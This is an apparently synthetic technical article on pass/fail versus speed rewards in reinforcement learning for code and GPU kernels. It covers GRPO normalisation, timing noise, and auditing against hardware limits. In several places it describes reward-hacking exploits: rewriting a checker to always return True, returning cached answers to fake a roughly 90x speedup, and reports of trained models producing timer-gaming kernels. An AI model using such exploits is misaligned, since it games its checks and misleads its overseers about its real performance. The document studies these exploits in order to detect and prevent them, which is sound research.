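# Speed rewards and pass/fail rewards in code training: does continuing pressure lead to exploits?

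## Training code models on tests and on measured speed

Reinforcement learning on code teaches a language model to program. The model writes programs, a machine runs and scores them, and training uses the scores to update the model. The score, or reward, can depend on whether a program works, how fast it runs, or both. A reward for passing tests stops rising once every test passes, but the model can usually increase a reward for measured speed by writing a still faster program, so training keeps favoring higher measured speed long after the code is correct.

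Training starts from a model that can already write some code. The model acts as a policy, which is a probability distribution over the programs it may write for a given task. At each step, the trainer draws several programs from the policy for each task in a batch, runs them and computes a reward for each. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that programs similar to the high-reward ones become more likely and programs similar to the low-reward ones become less likely. The next step draws from the changed policy. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, drew 16 programs for each of 64 problems at every step for 768 steps, so a single run sampled nearly 800,000 programs. At that scale, even a rare kind of program appears occasionally, and training makes it more common if it scores well.

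Researchers call training on tests or measured speed reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because a fixed rule computes the reward from something a machine can check. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older method, uses a second model to predict what people would prefer. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) points out that verifiable feedback can be binary or continuous. A test result is binary, and a running time is continuous.

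### Two rewards for one small task

The usual reward for code comes from unit tests, which run the program on known inputs and compare its outputs with the right answers. Under a pass/fail reward, a program scores 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. Some trainers instead use the share of tests passed, so a program that passes nine of ten tests scores 0.9. Both rewards have a maximum of 1, so they reach saturation, the point at which better solutions to a task no longer score higher.

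A speed reward depends on how a program's measured running time compares with that of a reference program. The speedup is the reference time divided by the new time, so if the reference takes 10 ms and the model's correct version takes 5 ms, the speedup is 2×. Trainers usually grant a speed reward only to programs that pass the tests, because otherwise a program could earn a high reward by doing nothing. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) used a simple version of this reward to train a model of the same name. An incorrect program earns 0, and a correct one earns 0.3 plus its speedup. The table applies their formula to five programs the model might write for the 10 ms task.

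| Program | Time | Speedup | Pass/fail reward | Speed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 1 ms | does not count | 0 | 0 |
| Correct but slow | 20 ms | 0.5× | 1 | 0.8 |
| As fast as the reference | 10 ms | 1× | 1 | 1.3 |
| Correct rewrite | 5 ms | 2× | 1 | 2.3 |
| Better rewrite | 2.5 ms | 4× | 1 | 4.3 |

The pass/fail column is the same for all four correct programs. The speed column keeps rising, and the formula sets no upper limit. Other designers cap the reward. For example, *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* describes a reward with an adjustable constant that sets the speedup at which the reward saturates.

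### How the scores change the model

Many of these projects turn rewards into weight changes with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Earlier methods train an extra network to predict the reward on a task, then compare each program with that prediction. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO omits this network and compares each program with the others in its group, which the model wrote for the same task. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from the program's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards to get the program's advantage. The update makes the program more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the change is stronger the further the advantage is from zero.

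Whether training favours a program therefore depends on the other programs in its group. Suppose the five programs in the table form one group. Under the pass/fail reward, the average is 0.8, and the four correct programs are equally far above it, so training favours them equally over the wrong one. Under the speed reward, the average is 1.74, and only the 5 ms and 2.5 ms rewrites are above it. The update makes the other three less likely, including the program that matches the reference and the slow correct one. A correct program can thus become less likely simply because the model has found faster ones. If every program in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update.

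Two further parts of GRPO limit how far the policy moves. One clips the effect of any single update, and the other, which is optional, subtracts a penalty that grows with the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. Li and colleagues left this penalty out, and Baronio and colleagues set it to zero so that the model could depart freely from its original behavior. Without the penalty, no term in the objective favors the kind of code the policy wrote at the start.

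### GPU kernels and KernelBench

Most of the work on speed rewards concerns GPU kernels. A GPU is a processor that carries out many simple operations at once, and a kernel is a small program that performs one computation on it. In CUDA, NVIDIA's language for its GPUs, a kernel is a function that N threads run in parallel, once each. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) includes the very simple kernel task of adding two rows of 128 numbers. An ordinary program could add the numbers one position at a time, whereas a kernel can give each position its own thread.

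Harder computations leave the programmer far more choices. A neural network may multiply two matrices, add a constant to each result and then replace the negative values with zero. Three separate kernels can do this, each writing its results to memory for the next to read back, or a single "fused" kernel can do it in one pass. Both give the same answer, at quite different speeds. The programmer must also decide how to cut the matrices into tiles and whether to use the chip's specialised matrix units, and the best choices depend on the size of the data and the model of GPU.

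Good kernels are valuable because AI companies run the same few computations an enormous number of times, and scarce because few people can write them. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of FlashAttention, a kernel for the central operation of the Transformer, the architecture behind modern language models. FlashAttention appeared in 2022, five years after the Transformer, and the version for NVIDIA's next generation of chips came two years after those chips were released. Models have also had little to learn from, since CUDA makes up 0.073% of The Stack, a large public collection of source code.

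Kernels appeal to trainers because the checking is easy to automate. A slow but trustworthy version of the computation nearly always exists, so a machine can compare outputs, time both programs and compute a reward without human help. Baronio and colleagues add that speedup is a continuous goal, unlike passing unit tests or producing an acceptable proof. The survey *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (2026) describes half a dozen reinforcement learning projects on kernels, some training models to write CUDA and others Triton, a higher-level language for the same purpose. Most of the evidence on what speed rewards do therefore comes from kernels. Kernels are a special case, though, because an ordinary application seldom has one fixed reference, one fixed input size and one number that sums up its speed.

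Many of these projects use KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 tasks that Ouyang and colleagues built. Each task starts from a piece of code in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, together with functions that generate inputs of one prescribed shape. The model must return a new version that computes the same thing faster, and may choose which operations to replace and how. The tasks fall into three levels:

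- Level 1 has 100 tasks with a single operation each, such as a matrix multiplication or a convolution. PyTorch already calls expertly tuned kernels for many of these, so the reference is hard to beat.
- Level 2 has 100 tasks that chain several operations together, which gives the model a chance to fuse them.
- Level 3 has 50 complete network architectures, among them the image classifier AlexNet and a small version of GPT.

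*Exploration Hacking* also lists a fourth level, made of models from the Hugging Face library, but the 250 tasks above are the main set. To test a kernel, KernelBench runs it and the reference on five random inputs and compares the outputs. It then times both over repeated trials, because even an unchanged program's running time varies a little between runs.

The benchmark's main measure, fast_p, is the share of tasks for which the model's kernel is correct and has a speedup greater than p. If a model attempts ten tasks, fails four, and gets speedups of 0.5×, 0.8×, 1.1×, 1.4×, 2.5× and 6× on the rest, then fast_0 is 60% (the share of correct kernels), fast_1 is 40% and fast_2 is 20%. If the last speedup were 60× instead of 6×, all three scores would stay the same, but the mean speedup, counting failures as zero, would rise from 1.23× to 6.63×. A single absurdly high speedup can therefore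 greatly raise the mean while having little effect on fast_p, which matters when reading reports of training runs that quote only one of them.

A measured speedup also depends on the reference used. PyTorch can run operations one at a time (eager mode) or compile them together first, and a kernel may be faster than one version but slower than the other. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) extends the benchmark by timing the reference with TF32, a faster, lower-precision mode of arithmetic, and by adding hidden correctness tests.

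Ouyang and colleagues intended KernelBench for evaluation, and it has no official split between training and test tasks. Baronio and colleagues trained their model on 180 of the 200 tasks in the first two levels and evaluated it on the remaining 20, plus 80 new tasks they wrote.

### Proxies, exploits and Goodhart's law

The designer wants code that is correct on every input and fast in real use, but the machine can record only whether outputs matched on some inputs and how much time the clock showed. Pass/fail and speed rewards are therefore proxies, or imperfect stand-ins, for what the designer wants. An exploit is a program that raises the measured score without doing the intended work faster, and reward hacking is earning reward through exploits.

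In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task that makes it easy to see when a model passes the check without solving the problem. The model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and it can edit both the file with its answer and the file that checks the answer. The proxy reward is 1 if the check returns True. The true reward, which the training algorithm never uses, is 1 if the expression equals the original target. Reward hacking is exactly the case where the proxy reward is 1 and the true reward is 0. The model can hack the reward by rewriting the check so that it always returns True, or by changing the target to a number it can reach.

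Kernel tasks allow subtler exploits. *TritonRL* (2025) describes programs that pass the tests by calling PyTorch's existing functions when the task asks for a new kernel, and Baronio and colleagues mention programs that copy the reference. Faking the speed itself takes only a little more effort. For example, if the timer calls a program 100 times on the same input, the program can do the full 10 ms of work on the first call, store the answer, and return the stored copy in 0.01 ms on each later call. Every output is correct, and the average time is about 0.11 ms, a measured speedup of about 90×. In real use, where the inputs keep changing, the program is no faster than the reference.

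Speed exploits also come in degrees, which Countdown-Code's two values cannot express. For example, a kernel might measure 4× faster when it is actually 1.5× faster and the rest comes from a quirk of the timer.

The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, he observed that a pattern found in past statistics tends to break down once someone tries to use it for control. People now apply the law to any case where optimizing a proxy breaks its link to the goal. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four ways this can happen, building on Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy*.

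- In regressional Goodhart, picking the highest scores on an imperfect measure also picks out the measure's errors. A coach who chooses players by height alone ends up with a team that plays worse than its height suggested.
- In extremal Goodhart, the highest scores lie in a region where the measure and the goal no longer go together. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play basketball.
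- In causal Goodhart, someone pushes up a measure that accompanies the goal without producing it. Carrying an umbrella does not make it rain.
- In adversarial Goodhart, other people manipulate the measure for ends of their own. When the British authorities in India offered a bounty for dead cobras, the story goes, people bred cobras to collect it.

These often occur together, and a speed reward is vulnerable to more than one. Timing noise causes a mild regressional effect, since the fastest of many measurements is partly luck, and repeated timing reduces it. The extremal variant is more troubling for a reward with no upper limit. Among ordinary kernels, one measured at 2× probably is faster than one measured at 1.2×, so a designer who checks a sample of them will find that measured speed tracks real speed. That check provides little evidence about programs measured at 90×. Demski and Garrabrant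 (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, warn that an extremal failure may not show under weak optimization and can then appear abruptly once the optimization is strong enough.

Under the pass/fail reward, the program that stores its answer gets 1, the same as an honest solution, so training doesn't favor it. Under the open-ended speed reward, it gets about 91, while the best honest program in the table gets 4.3. If higher measured speed always brings a higher reward, does training end up producing programs that only look fast?

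## What each reward still pays once the code is correct

Whether training produces programs that only look fast depends first on whether the reward still changes the model after its code is correct. A pass/fail reward changes the model less and less as it masters a task. A speed reward keeps favoring some correct programs over others as long as their measured times differ, and the usual form of GRPO treats tiny differences like large ones.

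### How the push from a pass/fail reward fades

Reduce one task to a single choice: with probability p the policy writes a program that passes, and otherwise it writes one that fails. A logit, which is an adjustable number θ that can take any value, sets this probability through the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The expected reward is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0, which is simply p. Training moves θ in proportion to the slope of the expected reward, and that slope is

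dp/dθ = p(1 − p).

The slope is 0.25 when the model passes half the time, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%. The model keeps improving, but each further gain takes longer. Once failures are rare, the failure rate is roughly inversely proportional to the number of training steps, so halving it takes about twice as many steps in total.

GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives the resulting update for a group of G programs of which k pass. In the one-logit case, the update equals √(k(G − k))/G, which is also the standard deviation of the rewards. It is largest when half the programs pass and zero when all of them do. Averaged over very large groups, it is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that a program passes. This gives 0.5 at p = 0.5 and 0.1 at p = 0.99,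 so the update shrinks more slowly than it would without the division.

Real groups are small, though, and at p = 0.99 most contain no failure. All G programs get the same result with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, which is 92% for eight programs at p = 0.99, and every advantage in such a group is zero. When these groups are included, the average push from groups of eight is about 0.026 at p = 0.99, compared with about 0.47 at p = 0.5.

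The same thing happens in full-size training. *PAPO* (2026) calls it "signal exhaustion" and reports it in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on right-or-wrong rewards. The share of samples with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% over the run, and accuracy leveled off at the same time.

### Why tiny speed differences count in full

Suppose the model now writes eight correct kernels for one task. Seven have a measured speedup of 1.50× and one has 1.52×. A pass/fail reward gives all eight a 1, and the group has no effect. If the reward is the speedup itself, GRPO computes the advantages as follows:

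1. The average reward is 1.5025.
2. The faster kernel is 0.0175 above the average, and each of the others is 0.0025 below it.
3. The standard deviation of the eight rewards is about 0.0066.
4. Dividing by it gives the faster kernel an advantage of √7, or about 2.65, and each of the others about −0.38.

By comparison, in a pass/fail group with seven passes and one failure, the failure has an advantage of −2.65 and each pass has +0.38. A 1.3% speed difference, which may be only timing noise, therefore trains the model as strongly as the difference between a broken program and a working one.

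The size of the gap doesn't affect the advantage. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, a paper on a model that recommends films and books. Their proof covers every case where one reward is higher than the others and the others are equal, however small the gap is. For eight samples, they get an advantage of 2.47 instead of 2.65 because they divide by seven instead of eight when calculating the standard deviation. They also add 0.0001 to the standard deviation, a common guard against dividing by zero, but this lowers the advantage by only 1.5% when the standard deviation is 0.0066.

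Their proof also explains why dividing by the standard deviation is fairly harmless under a pass/fail reward. In a group of eight that contains both passes and failures, the standard deviation is between 0.33 and 0.5, so the division scales up one such group at most about 1.5 times as much as another. The standard deviation of measured speedups has no such minimum. As a model settles on one good way to write a kernel, its speedups become more similar, and the division magnifies the remaining differences.

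Much of the remaining variation in reward may be noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as a true value plus a random error, so the variance of the rewards is roughly the sum of the two variances. If the true speedups of eight kernels have a standard deviation of 0.005 and the timer's errors have one of 0.01, noise makes up 80% of the variance. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which scales the true differences and the noise up together to a standard deviation of 1. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the error this noise causes in the update. For a given amount of noise, halving the standard deviation of the rewards quadruples the bound.

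Random timing noise raises the score of one kernel in this group and a different one in the next, so it mostly makes training wander and hides the real differences. A small error that repeats is more likely to produce exploits. If a coding habit makes the timer read 1% low every time, programs with that habit score higher in group after group, and the division makes training reinforce the habit as strongly as it would a large speedup.

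*Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes something close to this in image generation, where a learned model scores the pictures. When the scores in a group are almost identical, the division magnifies the gaps between them, which the paper calls an "illusory advantage". The image model then over-optimizes for spurious differences and ends up hacking the reward. Kernel training uses a clock, which does not have the biases of a learned scoring model, so the result suggests a similar risk there but does not show that it occurs.

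### Training without the division

Some trainers subtract the group's average but skip the division by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues for this because the division gives questions different weights depending on how much their rewards vary, which it calls a difficulty bias. The table shows the advantage of the odd one out in four groups of eight, with and without the division.

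| Group of eight | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|
| One pass, seven failures (pass/fail reward) | +2.65 | +0.875 |
| One failure, seven passes (pass/fail reward) | −2.65 | −0.875 |
| One kernel at 1.52×, seven at 1.50× | +2.65 | +0.0175 |
| One kernel at 90×, seven at 1.50× | +2.65 | +77.4 |

Without dividing by the standard deviation, the 1.3% difference counts for a fiftieth as much as the difference between pass and fail, which is much closer to what a designer would want. The last row shows the drawback of removing the division. When GRPO divides, no program in a group of eight can have an advantage above √7, which limits the effect of a single absurd measurement. Without the division, a speed reward with no upper limit carries almost all of that measurement into the update, and only the clipping of updates limits its effect.

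Several projects that train on speed have left the division out, for different reasons:

- Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, trained models to write fast solutions to programming-contest problems. They did not want to give extra weight to problems where "a single timing fluctuation creates an isolated reward difference".
- *AMDKernelVault* (2026), a project on kernels for AMD's GPUs, turned the division off because many early groups contained only failures or had very similar partial rewards.
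- Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DR. KERNEL*, compare each Triton kernel with the average of the other kernels in its group and do not divide. They also stop counting speedup at 3×, which removes the problem in the table's last row.

For pass/fail rewards, dropping the division seems to matter little. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics for 80 steps. The standard method finished at 52.6% accuracy. A version that dropped the division, and also changed how the loss depends on answer length, finished at 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, so the gap between the methods is about as large as the difference between those two runs. A trainer who drops the division may still need a higher learning rate, since *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that doing so shrinks the advantages nearly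 threefold when only one answer in a group of eight succeeds.

Continuous, noisy rewards behave differently. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* compared the two methods on open-ended writing tasks scored by a learned model. Dropping the division raised the trained model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 48.7% to 52.6%. The same change had little effect on mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards. These results fit the argument about the missing floor, although neither experiment involved a timer.

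### How CUDA-L1 keeps noise out of its timings

Ordinary timing is noisy enough for this to matter. When Chambon and colleagues reran unchanged programs on the machines that were also doing the training, each program's rank against a fixed set of human solutions moved by an average of 41 percentage points. They also cite an earlier project, PIE, that found apparent speedups of 1.91× between identical pieces of code. Bai, Kong and colleagues (2026) warn in *DICE* that GPU speedups near 1.0× are often statistically unreliable, because launch overhead, cache state or jitter can produce them. They avoided the problem in reinforcement learning by using a pass/fail reward.

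The most elaborate precautions come from Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, who trained a model on KernelBench tasks with the raw speedup ratio as the reward. They saw the measured time of one and the same kernel vary significantly from run to run, and took these steps before a speedup could count:

- Each evaluation has a GPU to itself. Sharing one made the times much more variable, even when the GPU seemed lightly loaded.
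- Every round runs both the reference and the new kernel, in random order, because whichever runs second tends to benefit from a warmed-up cache.
- The rounds continue for 30 minutes per kernel, which allows between tens of thousands and a million of them.
- The system sorts the measured ratios into seven buckets and averages each bucket. If the variance between the averages exceeds 0.005, it throws the evaluation away.
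- The reward is the median of the seven averages, so one freak bucket cannot move it far.
- The system cuts the result to two decimal places, rounding toward 1, so 1.118 becomes 1.11 and 0.992 becomes 1.00.
- If a speedup is above 3×, or more than twice the previous best, a second GPU of the same type repeats the test. The result stands only if the two measurements differ by less than 10%.

These steps remove most of the noise in a quick benchmark, but perhaps not enough to distinguish the 1.50× and 1.52× speedups in the example. The variance limit of 0.005 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.07. If the seven averages vary that much independently, their median has a typical error of about 0.03, which is larger than the 0.02 gap between the two speedups. Most kernels presumably vary less than the limit allows. Still, because some fluctuation remains, Li and colleagues count only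 speedups above 1.01× as meaningful in their results.

Rounding makes it rarer for timing noise to give a kernel an advantage, but it doesn't make that advantage smaller. Two equally fast kernels measured at 1.119× and 1.121× become 1.11 and 1.12. CUDA-L1 then applies GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation. If the other six kernels also come out at 1.11, the one at 1.12 gets the same advantage as if it were much faster than the rest.

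The protocol also takes a lot of GPU time. At 30 minutes per kernel, timing a group of eight takes four GPU-hours. At that rate, timing the nearly 800,000 programs sampled in the pass/fail run by Li, Liu and colleagues would have taken nearly 400,000 GPU-hours. Chambon and colleagues reduced the noise partly by making each measurement longer. The original tests for their contest problems took 0.088 seconds on average, so short that a disturbance of a few hundredths of a second could decide the ranking, so they wrote new tests with much larger inputs. They also moved the timing to separate machines and averaged over larger training batches.

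These measures don't protect against a program that makes the timer record a false time. The time will be false in every round, and usually on the second GPU too, so repeating the measurement only confirms the false score. CUDA-L1 produced such kernels early in training.

### What the speed formula pays for each improvement

A designer also has to choose how the reward rises with speed. The raw speedup ratio is popular, and both CUDA-L1 and *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) use it for kernels. Two alternatives are the logarithm of that ratio and the share of the reference's time that the program saves. The table gives all three rewards for a reference that takes 10 ms. The last row is the program that does the work once and then returns a stored answer.

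| Measured time | Speedup ratio | Logarithm (base 2) | Share of time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 ms | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 ms | 2.5 | 1.32 | 0.6 |
| 2 ms | 5 | 2.32 | 0.8 |
| 1 ms | 10 | 3.32 | 0.9 |
| 0.11 ms (stored answer) | 91 | 6.51 | 0.99 |

If the reference takes 10 ms, cutting the program's time from 5 ms to 4 ms raises the ratio of reference time to program time by 0.5, while cutting it from 2 ms to 1 ms raises the ratio by 5. In general, if the reference takes T and the program takes t, the ratio rises by about T/t² for each small unit of time saved, so saving a microsecond adds 25 times as much at 1 ms as at 5 ms. The logarithm of the ratio rises by the same amount for each halving, whether from 10 ms to 5 ms or from 2 ms to 1 ms. The share of time saved rises by the same amount for each millisecond saved and can never exceed 1.

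The raw ratio thus rewards an improvement more when the program is already fast. That suits someone who cares about how many times a kernel can run per second, but it also gives the largest rewards to the least trustworthy measurements. A 1% timing error changes the ratio by 0.02 for a 2× kernel and by 0.9 for one measured at 90×, but changes the logarithm by the same small amount in both cases.

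The formula interacts with the division by the standard deviation. If seven kernels tie and an eighth beats them, all three formulas give the eighth the same advantage of 2.65. They differ once the honest kernels have different speeds. Take a group with two kernels at 1×, three at 2×, two at 4× and one exploit measured at 90×:

| Kernel | Advantage under the ratio | Advantage under the logarithm |
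|---|---|---|
| 1× | −0.42 | −0.87 |
| 2× | −0.39 | −0.35 |
| 4× | −0.32 | +0.16 |
| 90× (exploit) | +2.64 | +2.47 |

When the reward is the ratio, the exploit raises the average to 13.25, so training makes even the best honest kernels less likely and hardly distinguishes them from the slowest. When the reward is the logarithm, training still makes the 4× kernels more likely. The exploit scores very well under both rewards, so the logarithm helps the model keep learning from the honest kernels but does not stop it from learning the exploit.

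*Surprisal-Guided Selection* presents the continuous reward as better than pass/fail because every sample gives a signal "proportional to its quality". That is true of the raw reward, but after GRPO processes it, a genuine fourfold speedup in the example above gets a negative advantage.

Chambon and colleagues made the only direct comparison of reward shapes here. They rewarded shorter average running time on contest problems, once on a linear scale and once on a logarithmic one. The shape made almost no difference with the larger tests, where 21.7% of the linear model's programs were correct and in the faster half of human solutions, against 21.2% for the logarithmic model. A pass/fail reward on the same tests reached 20.6% and produced more correct programs overall. Both speed rewards were calculated from running time, not from the ratio, so the experiment does not test the ratio's steep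 rise at high speeds.

### When the push stops, and what restarts it

A pass/fail reward stops giving a signal on each task the model masters, but a training set has many tasks. Bay and Yearick analyzed 215,608 mathematics problems that an 8-billion-parameter model had tried 64 times each. The model solved 7% of them every time and 4% never. In groups of eight attempts, 44% of the problems would give no signal, but the rest still would. Some trainers also discard the groups without a signal and sample more until they have enough that contain both passes and failures, so every update comes from tasks the model only sometimes solves. Those updates change the same weights the model uses to solve the tasks it has mastered. Pressure to pass tests can therefore last a long time, and it concentrates on the tasks where an honest pass is hardest.

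A speed reward, for its part, also fades if the model has nothing new to find. Suppose the policy knows two correct kernels for a task, with speedups a and b, where a is the larger, and writes the faster one with probability q. The expected reward is qa + (1 − q)b. If one logit sets q, the slope is

q(1 − q)(a − b).

This is the pass/fail slope multiplied by the gap in speed, a − b, with pass/fail being the case where a = 1 and b = 0. With speedups of 4× and 2×, the slope falls from 0.5 when the model writes each kernel half the time to about 0.02 when it writes the faster one 99% of the time, so an open-ended formula does not keep up the pressure by itself.

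Timing noise can keep some of the training pressure going. When every kernel in a group is correct and equally fast, a pass/fail reward gives no signal, but the measured speeds still differ slightly. If the eight programs were identical character for character, the resulting updates would cancel, because the advantages in a group add up to zero. In practice the programs differ in variable names, comments and the reasoning before the code, so training moves the model a little toward whichever wording happened to get a good timing.

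The more important source of pressure is a new, faster program. If the model chooses among programs using a logit for each, the slope of expected reward with respect to one program's logit is that program's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. Suppose the model has settled on a 4× kernel and now writes a 5× kernel once in a thousand attempts. Under a pass/fail reward, the difference is zero, so the discovery has no effect. Under the raw speedup ratio, the slope starts at about 0.001, rises to 0.25 when the model writes the new kernel half the time, and then falls again as the kernel becomes more common. A long run on a speed reward is a series of these episodes, each started by the discovery of a faster program.

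Rewarding further speed does not guarantee that the model will find larger speedups. When Liu and colleagues trained with a reward that kept rising up to a 3× speedup, the share of kernels at least as fast as the reference grew steadily, but the share reaching 1.2× leveled off after about 100 steps. The model kept finding safe, trivial changes and seldom found the larger ones that would have earned a higher reward.

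The faster program a model discovers can also be an exploit, such as the program that returns a stored answer, which is measured at about 91×. If a model that has settled on the 4× kernel writes that program once in a thousand attempts, and GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, the initial push toward it is about 87 times as strong as the push toward the legitimate 5× kernel.

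## Where honest speed gains end, and how to audit results beyond that point

A designer can often tell that a speedup of 91× is false without reading the program, because the GPU itself limits how fast an honest kernel can run. Every task requires some arithmetic and some traffic between the GPU's main memory and its processing units. A GPU can do both at once, so the shortest possible time is whichever of the two takes longer:

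hardware limit = the larger of (operations ÷ operations per second) and (bytes moved ÷ bytes per second).

Engineers also call this the speed-of-light bound. The calculation comes from the roofline model, which Williams, Waterman and Patterson published in 2009.

Suppose a task needs 10^12 arithmetic operations and 4 GB of memory traffic, and the reference program takes 10 ms. The GPU can do 10^15 operations per second and move 2 TB per second. The arithmetic takes at least 1 ms and the traffic at least 2 ms, so the hardware limit is 2 ms and an honest program can be at most 5× faster than the reference. A measured speedup of 18× would mean a time of 0.56 ms, in which this GPU can move only 1.1 of the 4 GB. Either the timer is wrong, the program skipped some of the work, or the task needs less work than the designer thought. An audit should check the program, the timing and the calculated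 limit before the result earns any reward.

### Counting the operations and the bytes

The number of operations follows from the array sizes, but the number of bytes is harder to determine because it depends on how much data a kernel can keep on the chip. *SOLAR* (Huang, Damani and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two consecutive matrix multiplications on NVIDIA's H100 GPU. If the first writes its result to main memory for the second to read back, the traffic is 2.03 MB and the runtime limit is 1.00 microseconds. A kernel that fuses the two moves only 0.99 MB, which lowers the limit to 0.82 microseconds. An audit needs to use the lower limit because an honest fused kernel could run in less than 1.00 microseconds.

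Even the lower figure assumes that the GPU reads each input from main memory only once. On-chip memory is small, so a kernel for a large matrix multiplication has to read some data repeatedly. Huang and colleagues can include these repeated reads in the calculation, which raises the limit. On KernelBench's single-operation tasks, PyTorch's average time is 4.3 times the simple limit but 1.9 times the one that accounts for on-chip memory. Checking results against the higher limit catches more exploits, but it will also flag legitimate kernels if the model of the chip is wrong.

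The lower limit on a kernel's run time also depends on the precision of the arithmetic. KernelBench supplies 32-bit numbers, but GPUs calculate faster with 16-bit numbers, and a kernel that converts the data may still pass the tests. Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026) allowed this conversion in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, so they audited kernels against the 16-bit limit. They flagged a kernel only if its time was more than 10% below that limit, to leave room for measurement error.

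Asking a language model directly for the limit is risky. When Huang and colleagues tried this with Claude Opus 4.6 on 270 KernelBench tasks, the model was right on 83%, but on only 38% of the network architectures in Level 3. Of its 46 wrong answers, 20 were off by more than a factor of ten, which is enough to make an audit miss an obvious exploit or flag an ordinary kernel as one.

### How SOL-ExecBench scores kernels against the limit

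NVIDIA's benchmark SOL-ExecBench, from March 2026, builds hardware limits into the score. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, took 235 problems from 124 AI models and calculated limits for NVIDIA's B200 GPU. Most problems come in about 16 input sizes. The calculation has three steps:

1. A program runs the PyTorch reference and records its operations and the shapes of the arrays that pass between them.
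2. A converter rewrites each operation in a standard index notation, from which the number of arithmetic steps and the amount of data follow directly. For an unfamiliar operation, a language model writes the conversion, and the system tests it by comparing its output with PyTorch's.
3. An analyzer adds up the arithmetic and the traffic, assuming that the kernel fuses operations where it can, and applies the formula for the hardware limit.

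One of the problems is a matrix multiplication followed by an addition. It moves about 126 MB and does 427 operations per byte, or about 54 billion operations in all. At the B200's 8 TB per second, moving that data would take 0.016 ms. The arithmetic takes longer, so it sets the minimum runtime of 0.06 ms.

The score compares the kernel's time, T_k, with the hardware limit, T_SOL, and the time of a baseline program, T_b:

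S = 1/(1 + (T_k − T_SOL)/(T_b − T_SOL)).

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. The table applies the formula to the 10 ms task, with a 2 ms limit and a 6 ms baseline.

| Kernel's time | Speedup over the reference | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 1× | 0.33 |
| 6 ms | 1.7× | 0.50 |
| 4 ms | 2.5× | 0.67 |
| 3 ms | 3.3× | 0.80 |
| 2 ms | 5× | 1.00 |
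| 0.56 ms | 18× | review |

Lin and colleagues treat a time below the limit as an "audit signal" and check both the kernel and the limit. They do the same if the baseline also runs faster than the limit. This is a useful test of the calculation because they have already vetted the baseline.

The benchmark's first results came from AI agents that tried to speed up the PyTorch references. With the reference as the baseline, their median score was 0.732, equivalent to closing about 63% of the gap between the reference and the limit. Most of these kernels therefore still had room for honest speed gains.

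Speedup alone would not have shown this. Lin and colleagues compared each kernel's speedup over PyTorch with its distance from the limit (its running time divided by the minimum time the hardware allows) and found the two uncorrelated (r = 0.10 on logarithmic scales). A kernel can be 10× faster than PyTorch and still take more than ten times as long as the hardware requires. Speedup multiplied by distance equals the PyTorch reference's own distance from the limit, which varies between tasks because some references are far less efficient than others. If it were the same for every task, a higher speedup would always mean a kernel closer to the limit.

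So the same speedup can be ordinary on one task and impossible on another. Huang and colleagues calculate that, on KernelBench, the hardware would allow average speedups over PyTorch of 4.3× on Level 1, 21.6× on Level 2 and 54.6× on Level 3, assuming fused kernels and ideal use of on-chip memory. A measured speedup of 18× would exceed the limit on a typical Level 1 task but be well within it on a typical Level 3 task.

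### Honest programs that beat the limit

A time below the limit does not prove that a program is an exploit. Lin and colleagues calculate their limits from the shapes of the arrays, not the values in them, so the limits don't account for savings that depend on those values. For example, if an array contains mostly zeros or repeated numbers, an honest program may be able to skip much of the arithmetic.

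A program can also replace the reference's method with one that needs less arithmetic. In one KernelBench task, the reference takes a list A of 4,096 numbers, places them on the diagonal of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix that is otherwise zero, and multiplies this matrix by another of the same size, B. Nearly all of that arithmetic is multiplication by zero. CUDA-L1, the model that Li and colleagues trained on measured speedup, wrote code that multiplies each row of B by the matching number in A instead. For an N × N diagonal matrix and a B with M columns, this reduces the work from about N²M steps to NM, and the new code ran 64× faster than the reference.

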